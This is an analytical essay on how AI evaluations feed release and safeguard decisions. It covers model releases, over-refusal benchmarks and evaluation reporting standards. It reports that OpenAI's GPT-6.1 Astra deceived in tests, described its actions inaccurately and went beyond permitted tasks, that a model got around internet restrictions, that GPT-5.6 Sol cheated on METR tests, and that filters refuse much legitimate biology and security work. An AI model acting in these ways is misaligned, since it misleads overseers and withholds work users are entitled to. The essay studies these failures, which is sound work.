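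However, the old thresholds were less binding than they looked. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Its May 2025 policy did not publicly define ASL-4, although the company was already treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

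The company could state in each risk report which findings would lead it to add safeguards or withdraw a model. This would keep much of the benefit of both approaches, because outsiders could hold the company to what it had said and the company would not have to pretend that one test score is decisive.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI intended to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. Mint also reported that it sometimes used external tools when doing so was unsafe.

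The model had improved in other ways. It was less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. But a more persistent model may be more likely to carry on when it should stop and ask. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this kind of choice as a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its actions.

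These results could change the decision because OpenAI had been planning to release the model, whereas Anthropic had chosen the stronger safeguards before it finished testing Opus 4. It was also easier to show that OpenAI's model had a fault, because a test can do that by producing examples. To remove the safeguards, Anthropic would have needed good evidence that Opus 4 lacked a capability.

Neither Rai nor Mint gives a failure rate or a pass mark, so it is still unclear how bad the results had to be to stop the release. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol even though it cheated in METR's tests. OpenAI may have found GPT-6.1 Astra much worse, or it may have raised its standards between the two decisions. A company choosing between OpenAI's models would want to know which.

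The tests may also not have been OpenAI's only reason for withholding the model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. OpenAI had also paused training of its most powerful models after one of them got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, though Mint notes that the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra. These events would have made a bad release more damaging to the company, so withholding the model would have made sense at a lower probability of harm.

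News outlets differed on whether the release was paused, shelved or cancelled. According to Asianet Newsable, the company planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. If so, acting on the tests mainly meant a delay and extra training, a much smaller loss than abandoning the model.

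## Evidence from deployed systems: slow repairs and unequal effects of safeguards

A developer that withholds a model after bad test results can train it further before anyone uses it. A company can also repair a system after deploying it, but people keep encountering the fault until it is fixed.

### An interviewing agent and its reviewers

The recruitment firm micro1 uses an AI agent called Zara to interview job candidates by video call, and in 2026 it ran roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), a preliminary working paper from October, examines the firm's evaluations of the agent from late March to August. Three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, about one a fortnight. They checked nine aspects of each interview, such as delays, interruptions and sound quality, and flagged critical failures. In 73% of the critical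 failures, the sound and picture were out of sync. Such faults are far from catastrophic, but they could harm a candidate's application.

The firm's average scores hid an improvement. One reviewer worked alone until 21 May, when a stricter one joined and began scoring about half of each batch. Suppose the first reviewer gives an agent 80 points. The agent then improves by 5 points, so she gives it 85, but her colleague marks 10 points lower and gives it 75, which keeps the average at 80.

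The real gap between these two reviewers was 0.79 standard deviations on interviews from the same batches. The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but Zhang and Esposito estimate a rise of about 0.10 after adjusting for the reviewers. The first reviewer's scores alone show a rise of 0.12, so the improvement does not depend on the adjustment. The improvement could still partly reflect a change in the candidates, since the firm was recruiting through different channels by the summer.

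Subtracting a fixed amount from one reviewer's marks would not have solved the problem. The stricter reviewer marked the agent down heavily for delays, but the rate at which he flagged critical failures was about 2.2 percentage points lower than his colleague's. If he had replaced her entirely, the firm might have concluded that the agent was getting slower and having fewer critical failures, even though only the reviewer had changed.

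Zhang and Esposito also estimated how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. Let P be the variance of the estimate just after the last evaluation, and q the variance that each further week adds. The uncertainty after h weeks, as a standard deviation, is

uncertainty = √(P + qh)

For this agent it reached 0.18 after four weeks and 0.25 after eight. The largest change they saw around a new release was 0.20. So after about five weeks without an evaluation, the firm could not have told whether a change that large had happened. The five-week figure is rough (95% interval: 1 to 21 weeks), partly because the agent's scores moved in a few jumps rather than steadily.

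### Results every fortnight, three changes in five months

Better scoring and fresher results help only if the firm can act on them. Zhang and Esposito prove that evaluating a deployed system has no value if the firm cannot repair it, or if it has decided in advance which repairs to make.

They also show that the value of an evaluation depends on how many repairs the firm can make. In their example, an agent has one of two possible faults, and that fault costs the firm 10 units. Each repair costs 1 unit, and an evaluation would reveal which fault is real.

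| Repairs the firm can make | Net gain without evaluation | Net gain with evaluation | Value of evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Two | 8 | 9 | 1 |

Without the evaluation, a firm that can make only one repair has to guess which one it needs, and it is right half the time. If it can make two repairs, it can fix both possible faults, so the evaluation saves it only the cost of the unnecessary repair.

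These results are theoretical, and Zhang and Esposito did not test them on the firm's data. The firm received evaluation results every fortnight, but its records show that it released changes to the agent's behaviour only three times in five months, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. Critical failures rose from 2.8% of interviews in late March to 6.3% around 9 May, when the next release was more than two months away. Zhang and Esposito think the firm was probably short of repairs rather than information. If so, weekly evaluations would mostly have added to the findings that the firm had not yet acted on.

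The release dates are weak evidence of a shortage of engineers. The firm's records show when programmers changed the code, but not how much more they could have done or how many repairs were waiting. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that the firm may have preferred to combine many changes into a few releases. In that case, it could have acted on findings sooner by releasing more often, without hiring anyone.

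The records may also be missing some repairs. The largest jump in the agent's adjusted score came between 21 May and 1 June, about seven weeks after the April release. If the firm caused the jump by changing something outside the main code, it was repairing the agent faster than the three dates suggest. Otherwise, something besides the firm's repairs raised the score, such as an update by the supplier of the underlying model or a different mix of candidates.

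It is also unclear whether the evaluations prompted any repairs. None of the recorded code changes cites an evaluation finding. About 63% of the changes came within a week after reviewers signed off a result, slightly less than the 67% expected by chance. The test was too weak to rule out an influence. In a simulation where every code change followed a finding, it detected the link only 37% of the time.

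In the spring, reviewers also scored a test version of the agent, and their average overall impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9. The scores for the nine technical aspects hardly changed, so a report without the overall impression would not have shown the problem. The faulty version never reached candidates, but nobody recorded whether that was because of the reviewers' scores or the engineers' own tests.

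Complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical issues, which supports the finding that the agent improved. This does not show that evaluation caused the improvement, because the firm evaluated the whole deployment and left no unevaluated group to compare with.

Zhang and Esposito therefore calculate what share of the reduction in complaints the evaluations would need to have caused to cover their cost. The reviewers cost $7,806 a month. In September, the firm received about 428 fewer interview complaints than it would have if complaints had kept pace with technical issues since May. If handling a complaint costs $100, the saving is $42,800, and the evaluations covered their cost if they caused at least 18% of the reduction. At $25 a complaint, that share rises to 73%. This calculation favors the evaluations because it leaves out the engineers'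 time and uses September's reduction, which was much larger than the average since June. A firm could get a better estimate by recording which finding led to each repair and deliberately varying how often it runs evaluations.

### One classifier, two companies

A repair can also make a system better for some people and worse for others. If evaluators find that a filter misses too many dangerous requests, the developer can make it stricter, but it may then refuse more legitimate requests. Most of those will come from people whose ordinary work resembles an attack, such as biologists and security professionals.

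Suppose an accountancy firm and a vaccine company use the same AI model, and each sends it 100,000 legitimate requests a month. Only 100 of the accountancy firm's requests touch on sensitive subjects such as viruses, compared with 30,000 of the vaccine company's. The developer tightens the model's filter so that it catches 95% of harmful requests instead of 80%, but it also refuses 20% of legitimate sensitive requests instead of 5%. The refusal rate for other legitimate requests stays at 0.1%.

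| | Accountancy firm | Vaccine company |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate sensitive requests per month | 100 | 30,000 |
| Legitimate requests refused, old setting | 105 | 1,570 |
| Legitimate requests refused, strict setting | 120 | 6,070 |
| Extra refusals | 15 | 4,500 |

If each refusal wastes £10 of staff time, the strict setting costs the accountancy firm an extra £150 a month and the vaccine company £45,000. Suppose also that, without a filter, each company would have a 0.1% chance each month of somebody using its account for an attack that costs it £20 million. By stopping another 15% of these attacks, the strict setting saves each company £3,000 a month on average. Overall, it leaves the accountancy firm £2,850 a month better off and the vaccine company £42,000 worse off.

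A report that gave only the catch rate would show a clear improvement. Adding the overall rate of false refusals would hardly help the vaccine company. If most of the developer's customers resembled the accountancy firm, that rate would rise only from about 0.11% to 0.12%. The vaccine company needs the rate of false refusals for sensitive requests, which it can apply to its own workload.

The strict setting might still be right for the public. At the vaccine company, it is justified if an attack would do more than £300 million of harm, and a regulator worried about a pandemic could easily assume more. But if the company checked its staff and secured its accounts well enough to cut the monthly chance of misuse to 0.01%, an attack would have to do more than £3 billion of harm to justify the strict setting. Checking users and securing accounts can therefore justify a looser filter, even for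 a regulator that counts all the harm.

### How often models refuse legitimate work

Published rates of false refusal vary widely. In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, American students defend computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests that these students made to three AI models. The models refused 12.2% of them.

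| Student's task | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to incidents | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The average would mislead both a team that mostly reads logs and one that mostly secures systems. The models date from 2024, so the rates may be very different today, and the refusal count includes answers that avoided useful detail. The study compares tasks, not professions, but it suggests that refusals are concentrated in particular kinds of security work.

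Newer models also refuse many biology tasks. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a hidden hazard. It tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, which refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones.

Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, so on this benchmark a refusal was weak evidence that a task was legitimate. Wintermute and colleagues deliberately made the hazards hard to spot, so the filters probably do better on ordinary requests. They do not claim that all of the routine tasks are perfectly safe, so some refusals of these tasks may also be reasonable. Several of the researchers work for biotechnology companies, which would benefit from fewer refusals.

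Most of the refusals came from filters that the providers run separately from the model. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. An evaluation of the model without its filter would therefore have missed most of the refusals affecting biologists.

A model can refuse many requests without being good at distinguishing dangerous ones from safe ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 prompts about protein design, divided equally into harmless, borderline and dual-use versions. Dual-use research has legitimate purposes but could also help someone cause harm. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

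Weidener and colleagues also calculated Youden's J, another name for H minus F, to measure how well each model's refusals separated the levels of risk. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although it ranked only seventh by share of prompts refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting dual-use requests. A buyer who took more refusals as a sign of better safety would have misjudged both models. But H minus F counts refusing dual-use research as a success, which a laboratory doing such work legitimately would dispute.

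Some filters may offer a better trade-off between blocking harmful output and refusing harmless prompts. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports that a filter called Llama Guard reduced a measure of harmful output from Gemini from 50.7% to 7.4%, but also refused 11.3% of harmless prompts about proteins. The researchers' own filter, built for biology, refused only 1.0% of the harmless prompts and left at most 0.5% harmful output on any of 32 models. A filter that does better on both measures resembles test C in the earlier example, which was better for every decision-maker. The new filter's advantage may be smaller in use, because its detection rate fell to 92% when the researchers tested it against deliberate evasion.

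### Different safeguards for different users

A developer can offer several filters if one cannot suit everybody. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which it had classified as Critical for cybersecurity. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, including writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version still helps with defensive work such as checking code for security problems.

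OpenAI planned to open the advanced capabilities first to a group of testers, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In its safety overview, OpenAI says it also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

This arrangement makes sense because the safeguards affect some users more than others. A security team may need a proof-of-concept exploit to show that a flaw is real before paying to fix it, whereas an accountancy firm would hardly notice a refusal to write one. Vetting also lowers the chance that a request is malicious, which can justify a looser filter for trusted users.

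The vetting probably has to happen outside the conversation. In the student competition, the models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of other requests. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may treat such claims as attempts at manipulation. Attackers can make the same claims, so they are weak evidence of permission without a separate check of the user's identity.

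Biosecurity researchers have proposed a similar system. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, argue that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge could contribute to a catastrophe, so developers can restrict it without blocking most research. Their benchmark divides 542 prompts into three groups:

| Content | Prompts | General users | Verified researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
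| Highest risk | 249 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Dual-use research | 149 | Refuse | Answer |
| Harmless biology, including questions close to the boundary | 144 | Answer | Answer |

They would give a few biosecurity specialists access to the first group after further vetting. Wintermute and colleagues also want different standards for an open consumer assistant and a platform for verified scientists. The two teams' agreement makes the idea more persuasive because they start from different concerns, one mainly about catastrophic misuse and the other about the burden on research.

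There is less evidence about how well tiered access works. OpenAI says that trusted customers with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a previous model, used it to speed up their defensive work. But OpenAI selected these customers, so their experience is not evidence about the defenders it left out. Students and small firms might find it hard to qualify. An attacker could also do more damage with a stolen account that has looser safeguards, so a developer would need to measure how often attackers obtain trusted access as well as how many legitimate requests it refuses.

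### Two proposals for evaluating AI in use

A developer cannot easily know what each customer does with its model. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose that an organisation work out what matters in its own setting before choosing any tests. The organisation would interview managers, staff and people the system affects, then turn their concerns into things an evaluator can measure.

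Their example is a railway operator with 1,000 employees that wants an AI system to rank job applicants. The staff ask whether the tool will save time or create more work, and whether they will rely on it too much. The operator records these concerns in a short "Context Brief", along with the points at which it must decide and the evidence it lacks, such as how often staff overrule the rankings. Some of that evidence can come from tests on a computer, but a test of the model alone could not show whether busy staff would simply accept the top-ranked candidates.

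The process could help the vaccine company notice that it needs to measure how often the tool refuses sensitive requests. But the sample brief does not say how often staff would have to overrule the tool before the operator stopped using it. Without such a threshold, the operator could measure the right thing and still not know what to do with the result.

The railway operator is hypothetical, and Holmes and colleagues accept that the example cannot replace observation of real organisations. They have not shown that the process leads to different tests or better decisions. The process also needs staff time and accurate internal records, which many organisations lack.

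The second proposal is for a shared testing service. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. FRAME plans to have thousands of people do realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report what happened, including when they corrected the system's work or gave up on it. Scripted chatbot sessions would cover the same tasks, so evaluators could see what these automated tests missed.

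FRAME would publish six groups of measures, covering usage, patterns of work, differences between groups of people, signs of harm, value to the organisation and wider social effects. It also plans panels of specific professions, such as nurses or civil servants. A panel of biologists could show how often a filter interrupts their work and how long they take to work around the delay, neither of which a single refusal rate reveals. The tasks would be simulations, partly to protect participants and confidential data, so results might not match what happens in a real laboratory.

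Schwartz and Waters report no trial results and leave the formulas for their measures to later work. Organisations would pay to sponsor trials, although FRAME says sponsors would have no control over its methods or what it publishes. Schwartz helped write both proposals, so they are not independent support for the approach. A first trial could test the approach directly by giving some organisations FRAME's results and others only the usual benchmark scores, then comparing what they decide.

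## What reporting standards ask for and what published reports omit

Most decision-makers see only a report of an evaluation, and even when the evaluation is good, the report may leave out what they need. Scale AI, a data company, recently published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the best models answered about 67% correctly. A release committee cannot tell from that figure whether to add a filter, because the committee does not know what score would justify one.

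Reports would fill this gap if they included decision linkage, a statement of which decision a result informs and which results would change that decision. For example, a developer might write that it will add a filter if a model scores above 60%. The committee could then see that a score of 67% means the developer will add a filter, and that the choice might change if a better measurement lowered the score to 58%.

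Several groups have written standards for evaluation reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to write a Model Report for the regulator. NIST, the US government's standards agency, introduces its draft guide, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents an online tool that gathers published results in one format. The similarly named *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) is a separate project that proposes a short evaluation summary.

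| Standard | Does the report have to name a decision? | Does it have to name what would change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Yes, the actions the developer took | Partly: evidence that would change the risk conclusion |
| EU Model Report | Yes, the decision to proceed | Partly: conditions under which the justification would fail |
| NIST draft AI 800-2 | Partly: how evaluators will use the results | No such requirement in published accounts of the draft |
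| Evaluation Cards | Partly: what the benchmark is intended for | Not in the plain-language summary |
| EvalCards | No | No |

### STREAM

STREAM merges three draft standards, one by each lead author, that built on a colleague's earlier checklist. The lead authors revised the merged draft after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also scored two recent reports against a near-final version to check whether different readers would reach similar conclusions.

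The finished standard has 28 criteria. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so a single test usually has to meet between 19 and 23. Most concern how evaluators built and ran the test, but a few relate directly to decisions.

For each important test, the developer must state which scores would indicate that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether it chose them before running the test. In one invented example, science undergraduates score 60% on laboratory troubleshooting, so a lower score is strong evidence that the model lacks expert ability.

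For the assessment as a whole, the developer must state its conclusion about the risk, what it did as a result and what evidence would have changed the conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered beforehand what would change its conclusion, publicly or with a credible third party. Read literally, this requirement would give full credit to a developer that admitted it had registered nothing.

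In another invented example, the developer says it would have raised the model to a higher risk level if at least three of five conditions had held. One condition was that testers got past the safeguards at least 40% of the time. Under this rule, a single condition can affect the risk level only if exactly two of the other four hold. If each of those four had an independent 20% chance of holding, this would happen about 15% of the time. With this statement, a reader who knew that none of the other four held could see that measuring the fifth more precisely would not have changed the risk level.

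A result that changes the risk conclusion may not change the decision. For example, a lower risk rating for Claude Opus 4 probably would not have changed the decision at launch. To show whether a result could change the decision, a developer would have to state what it would do at each risk level. STREAM's examples include this information, but its criteria require developers to report only the action they took.

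McCaslin and colleagues also ask how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, citing past releases where the team had only hours or days. A committee that receives an excellent evaluation the night before a launch may have no time to act on it.

Another criterion is that reports include any notable disagreements. In the standard's example, three of eight safety staff disagreed with the majority's view of the risk. A regulator with a low cost-loss ratio might want a safeguard if there is a reasonable chance that the more worried staff are right, even if the developer does not want one.

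STREAM also describes what existing reports leave out. Some developers have claimed that a model scores above the human average without saying which humans they mean. Others have given no human comparison. In its report on o3, OpenAI used a published test of laboratory protocols but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. This may have made the test more realistic, but outsiders need details of the change to interpret the score.

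It is hard to tell from STREAM how common these omissions are. McCaslin and colleagues tried the criteria on several real reports but did not publish the scores, and the graded report they show is only an illustration.

### The EU's reasons for proceeding

The EU code addresses the release decision more directly. A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter must explain in its Model Report why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable, including the safety margins it has allowed. It must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed.

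The conditions under which a company's justification for releasing a model would fail do not have to be test results. The company might write that its justification would fail if attackers found a reliable way around its filter. The regulator would then know what to watch for after release, but not whether any test result before release could have stopped the launch. To show that, the company could add that it would have delayed the model if testers had got past the filter in more than, say, 5% of attempts.

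The code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks are mandatory. A provider can show that it complies by following the code, and one that does not sign must show this in some other way. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, including with fines, on 2 August 2026.

Signatories send the full Model Report to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The regulator may therefore know the conditions under which a company's justification would fail, while a hospital buying the model does not.

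### Results with and without safeguards

McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing a model both with and without its safeguards. The test without safeguards shows what an attacker could do after getting past them, while the test with safeguards shows how much protection they provide and how they affect ordinary use.

Suppose a developer tests two models with the same set of dangerous requests. The table shows how often each model gives useful help.

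| Test conditions | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on, ordinary requests | 10% | 10% |
| Safeguards on, testers try to get past them | 11% | 60% |
| Safeguards off | 12% | 85% |

A report that gave only the first row would make the models look equally safe. Model X gives little help even without safeguards, whereas Model Y is dangerous without them, and determined testers can often get past them. This difference is especially important if the developer plans to make the model downloadable, because users could then remove the safeguards.

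Decision-makers also need both figures to judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost. In the simple cost-loss model, a filter prevents the whole loss, but a filter that lets some attacks through is worth buying only if it lowers the probability of harm by more than the cost-loss ratio.

For example, suppose a filter costs £3 million and an attack would cost £60 million. The filter is worth buying only if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 5 percentage points. Suppose the chance is 1% with the filter. If it would be 8% without the filter, the filter lowers it by 7 points and is worth buying. If it would be only 3%, the filter lowers it by 2 points and costs more than it saves. A reader given only the 1% figure could not tell which case applies.

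Under STREAM, the developer must state which safeguards were active and whether testers tried to get past them. For full credit, the developer must also describe how hard the testers tried. In one of the standard's examples, in-house testers spent 240 hours over six weeks developing ways past the safeguards. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether a low success rate reflects strong safeguards or a brief attempt to defeat them.

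Switching off safeguards does not always reveal a model's full ability. McCaslin and colleagues point out that one OpenAI model did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the training that removed its refusals had also weakened it. A developer that tested only the version without safeguards could have underestimated the danger.

STREAM does not strictly require both sets of results, because a developer can get full credit by explaining why it did not test the model under different conditions. If the explanation is only that the developer ran out of time, the reader learns why the results are missing but still does not have them.

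### An audit of published results

Reuel and colleagues measured omissions on a much larger scale. They extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff, and built a tool that flags missing information in published results. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

| What the tool checked | Result |
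|---|---|
| Results missing at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Basic settings supplied when developers and outsiders both reported a result | 0% by developers, 16.6% by outsiders |
| Median share of documentation fields filled in for a benchmark | 10.7% |
| Combinations of model and benchmark that only one party reported | 98.2% |

The basic settings include the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. Results for AI agents also needed a plan and limits for the test, but none included either.

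These figures depend on the sources the tool reads, so developers may have given some of the missing details elsewhere. The tool had a detailed description of only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, which probably explains much of the 10.7% median. One of the fields that were always empty is new and relies on developers to volunteer the information, so its emptiness shows little about their earlier reports.

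The evidence on conflicting scores is also less clear than it looks. Scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups of comparable results from several organisations. But only 7.2% of all model and benchmark combinations reported by several parties showed a gap that large between parties. The 5% threshold does not account for chance, which could easily produce such a gap on a short test.

The audit measures whether readers can repeat, interpret and compare results, which they need to do before relying on them. But even a complete card may not give readers enough information to make a decision. The tool gives non-technical readers a short note on what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. A hospital could use these notes to rule out an irrelevant test, but would still have to work out what score was good enough.

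Developers could set such a score in a plan they register before the test. Reuel and colleagues left most of these advance commitments out of the cards because published results rarely contain them. They instead provided a field for a link to the registered plan, but it was empty throughout their collection.

Their interviewees liked the cards, and one was impressed by how much time they saved. The researchers still plan to study more systematically how well people can use the cards.

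Dhar and colleagues made the EvalCard much shorter because they thought existing documents took developers too long to write and were too technical for many readers. It lists the languages and input types the developer tested, scores for ability and safety, and any footnotes.

Their sample card for OLMo 2, an open language model, gives a safety score of 80.6. According to a footnote, the score combines six sets of tests covering different aspects of safety. A buyer cannot tell from the card which kinds of failure lowered the score or how low it would have to be to rule the model out. The developer could add this in a footnote, but the format does not require it.

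### NIST's draft guide

NIST published its draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026. The draft is mainly for technical staff and covers benchmarks that software runs and grades. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), evaluators should first document what they want to measure and how they will use the results. They should also report their uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond what the test measured.

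A developer following this advice might write that it would use a test to decide whether to add a filter. The next step would be to state the score at which it would add one. Smith's account does not mention this step, and neither does Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which goes through the draft practice by practice.

The Princeton researchers mainly ask NIST to treat reliability as a separate goal of evaluation. Suppose two AI agents each complete 90 of a company's 100 routine tasks. The first always fails the same ten, so the company can give those to its staff. The second fails a different ten each time, so staff would have to check all 100. Both agents are 90% accurate, but the company might sensibly deploy only the first.

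The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. They want evaluators to run each task several times, vary the wording and report how severe the failures are. They also suggest that reliability thresholds should inform deployment decisions, as they do for aircraft systems. This would link the measurement to a decision, although their comment does not propose a threshold for AI.

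The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to acknowledge the non-technical people who rely on evaluation results, which increasingly inform insurance and regulatory compliance. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups praise the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible and suggest ways to expand it. NIST did not plan to publish the comments it received, so the only ones available are those that commenters chose to release.

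NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by late 2026. A July guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) still linked to the January draft.

### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

A second NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. The distinction affects any threshold based on a test score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the test could have included.

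Suppose a model takes a 100-question test several times and always gets the same 70 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%. But a different 100 questions might have been easier or harder, so its generalised accuracy could plausibly lie between about 60% and 78%. If the developer has said it will add a filter at 75%, the model is below that level on this test but might be above it on the wider set of questions.

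Let n be the number of questions and k the number of attempts at each. B is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same question. The uncertainty in a simple average score, as a standard deviation, is then

benchmark accuracy: √[W/(nk)]

generalised accuracy: √[B/n + W/(nk)]

More attempts reduce only the terms containing W. In the example, W is zero because the model always gives the same answers, so even a thousand attempts would not change the range for generalised accuracy. A test of 1,000 questions with the same success rate would narrow that range to between about 67% and 73%, enough to put the model below the threshold.

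NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A company might therefore pay more for the higher-scoring model with little evidence that it would do better on other questions.

Keller and colleagues analysed 22 models on three benchmarks, using a statistical method that also estimates the difficulty of each question. The method measured generalised accuracy more precisely than simpler methods but required more assumptions about the data.

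The method can also show differences between sets of problems with similar average scores. The models scored about 83% on both simple table problems and logical argument problems, but they answered each table question more consistently. A company could therefore more easily identify which table problems needed a human check, as with the first agent in the earlier example.

Generalised accuracy applies only to questions like those in the benchmark, so a vaccine company would have to judge for itself whether its work resembles those questions.

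### Whether longer checklists improve decisions

A developer could fill in every field of a long report without changing its decision. A contributor to Corporate Compliance Insights warns that organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that it covered the right risk. Dhar and colleagues describe a similar problem, "compliance washing", in which a developer satisfies a rule by disclosing incomplete or flattering information.

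STREAM does not fully avoid this problem, because it assesses only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report could meet the standard even if the evaluations in it were badly flawed. A fuller description of Anthropic's staff survey would not have changed the answer options that METR criticised.

Every STREAM criterion carries the same weight. If 22 criteria apply to a test, a report that fails only the criterion about evidence that would have changed the conclusion scores 21 out of 22, the same as a report that leaves out only the number of questions. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it fails any criterion, but a reader who saw only the total might think the two omissions were equally serious.

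Documentation also takes time that safety staff could spend on testing. McCaslin and colleagues reply that developers can meet many of the criteria in a few sentences, and they provide a template to help. They also replaced vague questions with specific ones. For example, they would ask whether someone independently checked the answers, rather than ask how the developer made the test, which is easier to answer with general statements.

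Reuel and colleagues score how complete each benchmark's documentation is, but they set no pass mark and publish no ranking, which gives developers less reason to fill in fields just to raise the score. A newer NIST draft, AI 200-2, describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. It was open for comment until 6 October 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The contributor to Corporate Compliance Insights sees the method as an attempt to avoid box-ticking. But an organisation could still choose an objective as vague as "deploy AI safely", which would not specify what result should stop a deployment.

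None of the designers reports an experiment testing whether their format improves decisions. McCaslin and colleagues point out that fields such as clinical medicine have benefited from reporting standards, but they give no figures on whether doctors then made better decisions.

The strongest argument for these standards is the few items that could affect what a developer does. Suppose a developer tells a regulator before a test that it will delay the release if the model scores above 60%, and the model scores 70%. The developer must then delay the release or explain why it changed its mind. Without the earlier statement, it could decide after seeing the score that only 80% would have been worrying.

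A developer could evade this by naming a result it does not expect. If earlier tests put the model near 70%, the developer might promise to delay the release only if the score reached 99%. The report would still meet STREAM's criterion, but the regulator would know that the test had almost no chance of stopping the release. The regulator could then ask for a lower threshold or a different test before the developer decided.

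## A worked evaluation report for deployment decision-makers

Test B from the earlier example catches 95% of harmful models and flags 30% of harmless ones. Suppose it has flagged a new model, and three decision-makers have to decide whether the model needs the £3 million filter. The developer would lose £10 million from an attack and the regulator counts a loss of £60 million, so their cost-loss ratios are 0.30 and 0.05. An attack on a payments company that wants to use the model would be unusually damaging. The company would lose £600 million, so its ratio is 0.005.

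A one-page report for all three might look like this:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the model should have the filter. The evaluators did not compare this with delaying or withholding the model. |
| Reversibility | The developer can add or remove the filter later. Nobody can undo an attack. |
| Choice without the test | If 10% of such models are harmful, the payments company and the regulator would want the filter and the developer would not. |
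| Result | Test B flagged the model. Out of 1,000 similar models, it would flag 365, of which 95 would lead to a serious attack. It would clear 635, of which 5 would. The chance of harm is about 26%. |
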